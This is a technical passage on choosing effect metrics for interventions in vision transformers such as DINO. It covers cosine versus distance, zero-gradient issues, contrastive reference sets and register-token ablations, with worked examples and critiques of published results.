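Suppose an image's vector is (3, 4). Change X turns it into (6, 8), and change Y turns it into (4, 3).

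| | Vector | Cosine with original | Distance from original | Inner product with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| After X | (6, 8) | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| After Y | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 1.41 | 24 |

X is the larger change by distance, but it has no effect on the cosine, which only Y changes. X is also the larger change by inner product, which, unlike distance, gives each change a sign. X raises the inner product by 25 and Y lowers it by 1.

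The appropriate ranking depends on how the vector will be used. An image search by cosine similarity returns the same images after X. A linear classifier without a bias term also makes the same prediction, but with higher confidence, because X doubles all the logits. Y can change both the search results and the prediction.

It also matters whether we read the vector before or after the final layer normalisation. Layer normalisation cancels any factor that multiplies the whole vector, so a distance measured before this step may consist largely of changes in length that normalisation then removes.

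If we scale all vectors to length 1, distance and cosine give the same ranking, because

distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine

The inner product is then the cosine itself, so the three scores can disagree only when lengths differ.

### The zero-gradient problem

Cosine with the original vector can't support a gradient estimate at the original image. To derive this, let v_0 be the original vector and v the altered one. The gradient of their cosine with respect to v is

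∂cos/∂v = (1/|v|) × (v_0/|v_0| − cos × v/|v|)

At v = v_0 the cosine is 1, the two terms in the bracket are equal, and the gradient is zero. An estimate that multiplies this gradient by the change in an activation is therefore zero for every head, neuron and token, including those whose removal would change the vector greatly. Squared distance also has zero gradient at v_0, because that is where it is smallest.

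For a small change δ, the real effect is

1 − cos ≈ |δ_⊥|² / (2|v_0|²)

where δ_⊥ is the part of δ perpendicular to v_0. For change Y, this gives 1.96/50, or 0.039, close to the true value of 0.04. The square also means that effects don't add up. If two heads each contribute the same small perpendicular change, removing both lowers the cosine by about four times as much as removing one.

The problem mainly affects gradient estimates of ablation, which start from the unaltered image. Running the actual intervention avoids it, and so does Integrated Gradients, because its path starts at a different image. Attribution patching from a corrupted image towards a clean one is usually safe too, because it computes the gradient at the corrupted vector, where the cosine with the clean vector is below its maximum.

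A related problem remains when the reference is a different image. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) explains the cosine between an image's vector v and the vector of its mirror image. Cosine doesn't change when v grows or shrinks, so its gradient has no component along v. If we score each component of v by multiplying it by the matching component of the gradient, individual scores may be large, but they always add up to zero. *HiLRP* therefore treats the vector lengths in the cosine's denominator as constants, which makes the scores add up to the cosine.

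However, this correction changes the metric from a cosine to an inner product divided by a constant, because the lengths are fixed. If the reference is the original vector, change X then has an effect of 25/25, or +1, although the true cosine stays the same.

When Nishankar and colleagues extended an earlier attribution method to the vision transformer PVT-v2 without rules for its new operations, the pixel scores for a class logit added up to 0.00 times the logit. The highest-scoring pixel still fell on the object in 80% of images, so a sum of zero is easy to miss in a heat map.

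### Projection onto the clean image

With a clean and a corrupted image, we can derive a score that has a sign and a useful gradient. It projects the change caused by a patch onto the difference between the two unpatched vectors:

projection = (v_patched − v_corrupted) · d / |d|², where d = v_clean − v_corrupted

The score is the usual normalised effect with d · v as the metric, so it is 0 for the corrupted vector and 1 for the clean one. Its gradient with respect to the vector is constant, d/|d|², so the metric adds no error to a gradient estimate, although the layers between the patch and the output can still add some.

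Suppose the corrupted vector is (1, 0) and the clean one is (3, 4), and we try three patches.

| | Vector | Distance from corrupted | Cosine with clean | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Patch P | (2, 2) | 2.24 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Patch Q | (5, −2) | 4.47 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Patch R | (0, −2) | 2.24 | −0.80 | −0.5 |
| Clean | (3, 4) | 4.47 | 1 | 1 |

Distance gives P and R the same score, although P moves the vector towards the clean one and R moves it away. It also gives Q the same score as a perfect restoration. By cosine, P appears to restore 97% of the difference, because (2, 2) and (3, 4) point in nearly the same direction. The projection correctly shows that P moves the vector halfway to the clean one.

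A patch can move the vector and still have a projection of 0, as Q does, so we should also report how far the patch moved the vector away from the line between corrupted and clean. This distance is 4.47 for Q and 0 for P and R. The direction d also includes every difference between the two images. If the cat photograph is darker than the dog photograph, a head that responds to brightness will appear to help restore the cat.

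When an ablation has no corrupted image, the dataset's average vector can replace v_corrupted. The unaltered image then scores 1, and an ablation can move the score above or below 1, whereas cosine similarity to the original can't exceed 1.

### Reference images and a contrasting set

A single pair of images gives a direction full of accidents. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, average over two sets of images instead. The reference set C (which they call the corpus) might contain tabbies, and the contrasting set F (the foil) might contain collies or random photographs. The score is the average similarity to the first set minus the average similarity to the second:

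score(x) = (1/|C|) Σ_{c in C} cos(f(x), f(c)) − (1/|F|) Σ_{r in F} cos(f(x), f(r))

Lin and colleagues prove that this equals the dot product of the image's vector, scaled to length 1, with a fixed direction w. This direction is the average of the reference vectors, each scaled to length 1, minus the same average for the contrasting set. It is something like a difference of class weights, computed from two sets of images. If both sets contain captions instead, w becomes the prompt difference for CLIP.

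In the earlier example, suppose the tabbies' average direction is (0, 1) and the collies' is (1, 0), so w is (−1, 1). The original vector (3, 4) scores 0.2, which means it is slightly closer to the tabbies' direction. Change X leaves the score at 0.2. Change Y lowers it to −0.2, so the vector is now slightly closer to the collies' direction, even though its cosine with the original fell by only 0.04. Swapping the two sets would reverse the sign of every score.

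Like Izadi and colleagues, Lin and colleagues used insertion and deletion tests. They measured the probability that a linear classifier on top of the encoder gives to the reference set's class. They compared four scores, two of which don't use the contrasting set. The following results use RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the score changes. The ImageNet images come from the same class as the reference set, while the bone X-rays, which are either normal or abnormal, come from the opposite class.

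| Score that ranks the pixels | ImageNet, same class: insertion / deletion | X-rays, other class: insertion / deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the image itself | 0.396 / 0.160 | 0.330 / 0.433 |
| Similarity to the image itself, minus contrasting set | 0.424 / 0.141 | 0.307 / 0.472 |
| Similarity to reference set | 0.394 / 0.166 | 0.497 / 0.269 |
| Similarity to reference set, minus contrasting set | 0.456 / 0.126 | 0.590 / 0.181 |
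| Random ranking | 0.269 / 0.268 | 0.406 / 0.407 |

Higher insertion and lower deletion are better, so the full score is the best in both columns. On ImageNet, the reference set alone does no better than the image itself, and the gain appears only after the subtraction. On the X-rays, similarity to the image itself does worse than a random ranking, probably because the pixels that keep a normal X-ray similar to itself are evidence against "abnormal". The full score also led in nearly all the other comparisons. One exception was on small photographs, where similarity to the image itself had slightly better insertion with Integrated Gradients (0.403 against 0.386).

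Using the classifier makes this test more independent than one based on the contrastive score. The full method also won on the contrastive score, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge is unsurprising. But the encoders tested were convolutional networks, and the interventions changed pixels rather than heads or tokens. A natural extension would be to patch a head of a DINO model and score the change along w.

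Results from DINO suggest that reference images can work for it. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) classified each ImageNet image by a vote among the training images with the most similar vectors, with no trained classifier. A small DINO model got 78.3% right this way, so images with similar vectors usually belong to the same class.

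Lin and colleagues got good results with even one reference image, and sets of 20 or more all gave similar results. They used 1,500 contrasting images, based on a bound on the difference between the sample average and the true average. For a margin of 0.05 and 99% confidence, the bound requires about 1,060 images if the vectors have no negative entries, as in their ResNets. A vision transformer's vectors do have negative entries, and the corresponding bound requires about 4,240. In practice, the number of contrasting images made little difference to their results.

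The content of the sets matters more. If the tabbies are indoors and the collies outdoors, w will partly measure the setting. Lin and colleagues point out that the method gives a score even when the encoder has learned nothing about the reference class. Checking first that w separates new images of the two classes would detect this.

The contrasting set also affects the zero-gradient problem. If the reference set contains only the image itself, its similarity term has zero gradient at the original, so a gradient estimate there measures only movement away from the contrasting set. If the reference set contains other images instead, both terms normally contribute to the estimate.

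### DINO's training head

DINO models have an output head during training, but users normally discard it. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) explains that this head differs from the official DINOv2 class heads, which come from later supervised training. Those class heads take the CLS token and the average of all patch tokens as input, so patch tokens directly affect the class logits, unlike in a standard vision transformer.

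Caron and colleagues trained DINO with two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, in the following way:

1. Take two large crops and several small crops of the same image, and alter their colours and sharpness at random.
2. Run all the crops through the student, but only the large ones through the teacher.
3. In each network, pass the final CLS state through a head that produces 65,536 scores, and apply softmax.
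4. Train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for a different crop.
5. Update the teacher's weights to a slowly moving average of the student's.

The loss for a pair of crops is

loss = −Σ_k P_t(k) log P_s(k)

where P_t and P_s are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for output k. The head consists of a three-layer MLP, a step that scales the result to length 1, and a final linear layer. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) traces this design to the problem of dimensional collapse, in which different coordinates of a representation carry redundant information.

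*DINOv2* (2023) calls the outputs of its training head prototype scores. A prototype works like an unnamed class, so a researcher with the full checkpoint could use several classifier metrics. The difference between two prototype scores is a logit difference, and the highest-scoring images can help the researcher guess what each prototype represents. KL divergence between the distributions before and after an intervention covers all prototypes at once, but it has no sign. DINOv2 also has a second head that scores the patch tokens the student had to fill in, so patch tokens can have a direct effect on a training output.

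### The loss as an effect metric

An intervention can raise or lower the training loss, because it can make the student agree with the teacher less or more than before. Measuring this change requires no labels, text or reference images, but the result depends on whether we alter the student or the teacher.

| | Teacher's probabilities | Student's probabilities | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.36 |
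| Student improved | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Student damaged | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Both give one fixed answer | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.06 |

In the last row, an ablation has made both networks produce the same confident output for every image. The representation is useless, but the loss is lower than in any other row because the two outputs match exactly. During training, DINO prevents this collapse by subtracting a running average from the teacher's scores and sharpening its probabilities. A test on a frozen model with a fixed average doesn't have the same protection, so the teacher should stay unaltered when we use the loss to score ablations.

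The crops should differ as well. The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's score for prototype k is

(P_s(k) − P_t(k)) / τ

where τ is the student's softmax temperature. If an identical, unaltered teacher processes the same crop with the same softmax settings, the two distributions match and the gradient is zero. The loss is then at its minimum, so no ablation can improve it, which is the same defect as with cosine to the original vector.

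Even with a proper set-up, the loss measures consistency across crops. A component that encodes where an object is in the frame could make two crops of the same image harder to match. Ablating that component might lower the loss, even though performance would get worse on a task such as locating the object.

### The object-binding study

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, used the training loss to score an ablation in DINOv2-Large. They wanted to know whether the model represents which patches belong to the same object. They first trained a probe on pairs of patch tokens x and y:

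probability of same object = σ(xᵀ W y + b)

Here σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and W and b are learned. The probe is quadratic because it multiplies the two tokens together, as attention does. It reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". The best probes on a supervised ViT and CLIP reached 84.2% and 82.9%. Accuracy was only 76.3% on MAE, a model trained to fill in missing pixels.

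To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues intervened at layer 18, where the probe worked best. They used the probe's weights to extract a "binding vector" from each patch token, then shuffled these vectors among the patches of the same image.

They measured the outcome in three ways. Two were segmentation scores, which give the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions, either for object classes or for individual objects. To compute these scores, they trained new linear heads on the altered activations. The third measure was the DINO loss, with the pretrained model as both student and teacher.

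| Binding vectors shuffled | Segmentation by class | Segmentation by individual object | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |

The full shuffle lowered the class score by 11% and the individual-object score by 20%, and raised the loss by 9%. We would expect the larger drop for individual objects if the binding vectors help to tell one object from another. The segmentation heads were retrained on the altered activations, so the drops mean that a new linear readout couldn't fully recover the information.

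The loss and the individual-object score respond differently to the amount of shuffling. Shuffling half the vectors causes 72% of the full rise in the loss but only 54% of the full drop in the score.

Li and colleagues conclude that ablating the binding information works against the training objective. The rise in loss supports this, but it doesn't show that disrupting object membership caused the rise. Moving any large part of a token to another patch might disturb the model, and they report no control that shuffles random directions of the same size. They also assume that the probe cleanly separates binding from other features, and they acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between binding and task performance.

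Li and colleagues left out the loss term for hidden patches and the one that spreads the vectors of different images apart. The first omission matters here because the intervention alters patch tokens, while the remaining term is computed only from the CLS token. They also don't say whether they shuffled the teacher's activations as well as the student's. If they shuffled both, some of the damage could cancel out, and 0.6749 might understate it.

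In a second experiment, they used hand-drawn object outlines to move each patch's binding vector towards the average for its object. The score for individual objects rose from 35.14 to 36.37 with a half-strength change and to 37.02 with a full one. The score for classes rose to 44.91 at half strength but fell to 43.59 at full strength, slightly below where it started. The loss couldn't be used as a third measure, because the small crops divide the image into different patches and the object averages are undefined for them. Such disagreements between scores are a reason to test DINO models on several tasks. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) does this when it replaces register tokens, and it also measures cosine similarity.

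## Register tokens in DINO models, scored by several tasks

Researchers usually judge a DINO model by how well its frozen features work on a range of tasks, so we can measure an intervention by its effect on each task. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado did this for register tokens in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*. The measured importance of the registers varied widely between tasks and depended even more on what replaced them.

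### Why some models have registers

Registers are extra tokens that, like the CLS token, don't correspond to any part of the image. Unlike the CLS token, they normally aren't used in the output. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, added them to fix a defect in models such as DINOv2. In the largest DINOv2 model, about 2% of patch tokens, mostly in uniform background areas, had vectors roughly ten times as long as those of the other patch tokens.

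Patch tokens with unusually long vectors held little information about their own patch but a lot about the whole image. A linear probe on one of them identified types of aircraft with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary patch token. A probe for the token's position was less accurate on these tokens (22.8%) than on ordinary ones (41.7%). Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model was using uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they trained models with dedicated tokens for this purpose, the unusually long patch vectors disappeared.

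The benefit of adding registers to DINOv2 depended on the metric. ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%, but a method that locates objects without labels succeeded on 55.4% of images, up from 35.3%. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* reports a similar pattern from processing CLS and patch tokens separately. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 85.3%, while a segmentation score rose from 45.7 to 47.3.

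### The experiment

Parodi and colleagues compared DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and DINOv3, which also has four but differs in its training and architecture. They tested a small and a base version of each, all with 12 layers. The results below are for the small versions unless stated otherwise.

They replaced either the CLS token or all the registers after every layer, so that later layers couldn't restore the original values. They then measured the final features in five main ways.

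| Readout | Tokens it uses | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | CLS | A linear probe chooses among 1,000 ImageNet classes |
| Retrieval | CLS | For 2,000 images, a search by cosine similarity looks for another view of the same image |
| Correspondence | Patches | Each patch is matched to the most similar patch in another view, and a match within one patch of the right place counts as correct |
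| Segmentation | Patches | A linear probe assigns each patch to one of 21 classes, and the score is the overlap with the true regions |
| Cosine similarity | Patches | Each patch vector is compared with its value in the unaltered model |

The retrieval and correspondence tasks use random crops of one image with altered colours as views. Parodi and colleagues also tested correspondence on 12,234 pairs of real photographs.

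### One intervention, several effects

Replacing tokens with zeros changed the scores as follows, in percentage points.

| Model | Tokens set to zero | Classification | Correspondence | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 without registers | CLS | −73.1 | −15.9 | −37.1 |
| DINOv2 with registers | CLS | −67.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| DINOv2 with registers | Registers | −18.9 | −4.8 | −9.6 |
| DINOv3 | CLS | −61.9 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
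| DINOv3 | Registers | −36.6 | −21.1 | −30.9 |

In both models with registers, the CLS token matters more than the registers for classification but less for correspondence and segmentation. On retrieval, zeroing the registers of DINOv2 lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

Zeroing CLS necessarily ruins classification in this test, because the probe takes the final CLS vector as its input and the intervention overwrites that vector after the last layer too. The probe therefore receives the same input for every image and predicts the same class, which is right for 0.1% of images. Any constant vector would have this effect, so replacing CLS with its average also gave 0.1%. Parodi and colleagues take this second result as evidence that CLS carries information specific to each image, while registers don't need to. But the result would be the same even if the model made no use of CLS before the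 last layer. The comparison with registers is uneven because none of the readouts takes a register as input. A fairer test would replace CLS only up to the second-to-last layer and let the last layer write to it normally.

The small effect on retrieval is also weak evidence about registers, because the unaltered model already found the right image 99.6% of the time. The error rate more than doubled, from about 0.4% to about 1.0%. The right image usually scores far above the others, so the features can get much worse before another image ranks first. The intervention also affects both views, so any shift they share may partly cancel in the comparison. Searching a much larger collection of similar images would be more informative.

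Percentage-point losses are hard to compare across tasks, even without a ceiling effect. Zeroing the registers of DINOv2 lowered correspondence between views of the same image from 69.1% to 64.3%, a relative loss of 7%. Correspondence between real photographs fell from 35.7% to 26.2%, a relative loss of 27%. The loss on real photographs is only half the classification loss in percentage points, but almost the same in relative terms (28% for classification).

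The threshold for a correct match has a similar effect. For DINOv3, zeroing the registers lowered the score by 18.2 points (40%) when only exact matches counted, 21.1 points (27%) with a tolerance of one patch, and 18.9 points (22%) with a tolerance of two. Loosening the threshold reduced the relative loss but not the loss in points, which was largest with a tolerance of one patch.

The same intervention can improve performance on one task and reduce it on another. In the base version of DINOv3, zeroing CLS raised correspondence from 77.1% to 79.5% but lowered segmentation from 83.4% to 82.8%. The effect also depends on the layer where it is measured. When Parodi and colleagues trained classification probes at each layer of the small DINOv3, zeroing the registers improved accuracy at intermediate layers and greatly reduced it only at the end.

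Parodi and colleagues don't say whether they trained new probes on the altered features. If they reused the original ones, part of the drop in performance may come from probes that no longer fit the features rather than from missing information. Retrieval and correspondence involve no training, so they avoid this ambiguity.

### Changing the replacement

Zeros are an unusual input for layers trained with registers, so Parodi and colleagues tried three other replacements. The first was the average register vector at each layer, computed from 5,000 images. The second was random noise with the same mean and variance as the registers in every coordinate. The third was the registers of other images in the same batch, shuffled again at every layer.

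| Model | Registers replaced with | Classification, % | Correspondence, % | Segmentation, % | Patch cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers | Nothing (unaltered) | 67.3 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 1.000 |
| DINOv2 with registers | Zeros | 48.4 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 0.605 |
| DINOv2 with registers | Averages | 67.0 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 0.959 |
| DINOv2 with registers | Noise | 67.0 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 0.955 |
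| DINOv2 with registers | Other images' registers | 67.8 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 0.952 |
| DINOv3 | Nothing (unaltered) | 62.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 1.000 |
| DINOv3 | Zeros | 25.4 | 57.8 | 47.6 | 0.584 |
| DINOv3 | Averages | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 0.999 |
| DINOv3 | Noise | 62.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 0.998 |
| DINOv3 | Other images' registers | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 0.998 |

Replacing the register tokens with anything other than zeros keeps every task score within about one point of the original. In DINOv3, replacing them with zeros lowers the classification score by 36.6 points, while using averages does not lower it. The base models show the same pattern.

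The replacement therefore also determines how much the choice of metric matters. With zeros, the estimated importance of registers varies widely between tasks. With the other replacements, results on all three tasks show that the model doesn't need the particular image's registers, and only cosine similarity changes clearly, mainly in DINOv2. Comparing metrics using zeros alone would mostly measure each task's sensitivity to a disruption that no real image causes.

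A likely explanation is that zeroing the registers shifts attention to the patches. In the last layer, the CLS token directs 17.9% of its attention to registers in DINOv2 and 29.1% in DINOv3. Suppose a head gives registers a total weight of 0.3, but their value vectors are close to zero. The other 0.7 goes to patches with an average value of v, so the head's output is about 0.7v. If the head stops attending to the registers once they are zeroed, the patches get all the attention and the output rises 43% to v. Replacing the registers with average ones would keep the attention about the same and leave the output near 0.7v.

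*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) finds evidence that some registers work like this, absorbing attention while contributing very little. Others produce updates that vary along only a few directions. An average value could be a good substitute in both cases. The attention patterns Parodi and colleagues measured also fit this explanation. They compared the patterns using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. In the last layer of DINOv3, the divergence was 0.177 after zeroing the registers and 0.001 after replacing them with averages.

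Zeroing the registers is still informative, because zeros aren't equally harmful everywhere. Zeroing four random patch tokens lowered classification scores by at most 1.0 point in the small models and 2.3 points in the base models. The model needs plausible vectors in the register positions, but they don't seem to have to come from the same image, at least for these tasks.

Zeroing registers one at a time leads to a different error. In the base version of DINOv3, zeroing a single register lowered the classification score by 0.9 to 1.7 points, and the four separate drops add up to 5.2 points. Zeroing all four together lowered the score by 36.5 points. Perhaps the remaining registers take over the attention that the zeroed one would have received, which would be a form of self-repair. Scores for single registers would then greatly understate how much the model depends on the group.

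The same doubts about zeroing apply to another of the study's conclusions. Zeroing CLS lowered segmentation scores by 37.1 points in DINOv2 without registers but by only 0.7 with them, and Parodi and colleagues infer that registers make patch tokens less dependent on CLS. They report the effect of replacing CLS with an average CLS vector only for classification, where failure is guaranteed. Measuring segmentation after the same replacement would show whether patches in the model without registers depend on the CLS token's content or only on having a plausible vector in its place.

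### What the cosine similarity detects

A cosine similarity of 0.95 can represent a fairly large change. If a vector keeps its length, a cosine of 0.952 means it has moved by 31% of that length. The corresponding figure for zeroed registers in DINOv2 is 89%. In DINOv3, the other three replacements move patch vectors by only 4% to 6%, so it is unsurprising that the tasks show no effect. It is unclear why a change of about 30% in DINOv2 has so little effect on task scores.

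The change may be irrelevant to anything we would want from the model, or these tasks may not measure what changed. The segmentation probe, for example, compares 21 class scores, so its predictions depend on at most 20 directions in a 384-dimensional space. A change in a random direction would have only about 5% of its squared length within those 20 dimensions. Correspondence uses the whole vector, but it compares two altered images with each other and could miss a shift common to both. Classification doesn't use the patch tokens, so its stability isn't evidence of whether the changes in them matter.

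The tasks in the register study might miss some of the information that registers hold. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a sparse autoencoder on DINOv2 and found hundreds of features that activate only on registers, compared with one that activates only on CLS. Many of the register features respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur, lens effects or artistic style. None of the tasks directly tests for these properties.

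We could test this by training probes for blur and lighting on the patch tokens, then replacing the registers with those of other images and training new probes. A drop in accuracy would mean that cosine similarity had measured a real loss that segmentation had not. If accuracy did not drop for many such properties, the change would more likely be irrelevant.

Parodi and colleagues limit their conclusion to frozen features and leave open whether registers matter more for few-shot adaptation or image generation. Some systems use register content directly, so swapping in another image's registers could do much more damage in them. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) uses register features from a frozen vision transformer to guide image generation. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model that uses registers to exchange information between images in a sequence,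 and reports that the registers are then useful for other tasks.

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds registers to finished models without retraining and gets performance comparable to that of models trained with them. A register therefore doesn't need a learned starting value. This doesn't show that register content is unimportant, because an untrained register can still collect information from each image as the model runs.

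### Which features each task uses

Fel and colleagues also examined which features different tasks rely on. Their autoencoder has 32,000 features, which they call concepts, and represents each token with about eight of them. They studied linear heads for classification, segmentation and depth estimation on the base version of DINOv2 with registers.

Because the heads are linear, Fel and colleagues could score each feature by its average direct effect on an output:

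importance of feature i = (average activation of i) × (d_i · w)

where d_i is the feature's direction and w is the head's weight vector for that output. The score can be high for a feature that is equally active on every image, even though such a feature can't help to tell images apart.

| Task | Images | Features with the highest importance |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | ImageNet | A wide range, including objects, their parts and "elsewhere" features |
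| Segmentation | ADE20K | Object boundaries, for all of the top 50 |
| Depth | NYU indoor scenes | Perspective lines, shadows, and changes in texture or fine detail |

The "elsewhere" features activate on most of the image except the object, but they depend on the object being there. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of these was among the three most important features. Fel and colleagues investigated what drives them by hiding random parts of each image, using 8,000 runs per explanation. Hiding the animal reduced the feature's activation the most. A reader who saw only a heat map of where the feature activates would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the background itself.

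The importance of these features also depends on which tokens the classifier uses. DINOv2's class head takes both CLS and the patch average as input, so activity on background patches can directly affect the class scores. The same activity would have no direct effect on a probe that uses only CLS, like the one in the register study.

For depth, Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways, including blurring and geometric warping, and recorded how the 100 most important features responded. This analysis produced the three groups in the table, although many features responded to more than one kind of cue.

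The tasks used mostly different features, and classification used the most. Fel and colleagues suggest that classification used more partly because its head has a higher rank, so its outputs can depend on more independent directions. The classification head has 1,000 classes, whereas the depth head has 256 distance ranges. A count of important features may therefore reflect the number of outputs as well as the difficulty of the task. The three heads were also trained on different datasets, so some of the differences may come from the images.

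### Ranking layers and heads

In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of different datasets by testing three tasks on the same indoor scenes. They trained linear probes at each of the 24 layers of DINOv2-Large. Probes for surface normals (the directions in which surfaces face) worked best at layer 18, those for depth at layer 21, and those for object classes at layer 24, the last layer.

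*DINOv3* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a model with 7 billion parameters. Classification and segmentation improve steadily through the layers, while depth estimation, tracking and 3D matching peak around layer 32. But even on the tasks where intermediate layers do best, they are only slightly better than the last layer, so the difference may be small in practice. A ranking of layers should therefore include the scores, since the order alone could make a tiny difference look important.

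Two rankings for the same task can also differ. Zhou and colleagues trained a single depth probe on the combined features of four layers and calculated each layer's share of what they call energy.

| Layer | DINOv2 | MAE | iBOT (a hybrid of the two training methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.2% | 19.5% | 26.9% |
| 12 | 35.8% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| 18 | 36.7% | 32.7% | 22.4% |
| 24 | 10.3% | 19.4% | 22.3% |

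The formula for energy uses the singular values and vectors of the probe's weight matrix, but summed over all of them it reduces to

energy share of layer i = |W_i|² / Σ_j |W_j|²

where |W_i|² is the sum of the squared probe weights for that layer. It doesn't include the activations. If the features of one layer are twice as large as those of another, the probe can get the same output from them with half the weight and a quarter of the energy. The probe can also give a layer little weight because other layers already supply the same information. The 10.3% for DINOv2's last layer is therefore not an estimate of how much accuracy we would lose by removing it.

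Decoder strength also affects comparisons between models. With a linear probe, depth accuracy was 0.916 for DINOv2 and 0.603 for MAE. With a decoder that combines information across patches, the accuracies were 0.948 and 0.702, which reduced the gap from 0.31 to 0.25. MAE holds more depth information than a linear probe on single patches can recover, so scoring an intervention with such a probe could miss some of its effects.

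For individual heads, the evidence comes mainly from attention patterns. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) selects heads in DINOv3 by how well their similarity maps match objects. In one photograph, it rejects four of the 12 heads in the last layer because heads 5 and 6 miss parts of a man and heads 7 and 11 include much of the background. Those are good reasons not to use these heads to locate the man, but the "elsewhere" features in DINOv2 show that background tokens can still carry information about an object's class.

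*Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) adds losses to DINOv2-style training that encourage heads to attend to different regions. In a picture of doughnuts in front of a box, four heads attend mainly to individual doughnuts, and another attends to the box but not the doughnuts. The first four probably matter more to a score for segmenting doughnuts, and the other to a score for segmenting the box. Attention maps alone can't confirm this, because a head may attend to a region without passing on anything that the task uses. We would have to replace each head's output with its average and measure both scores.
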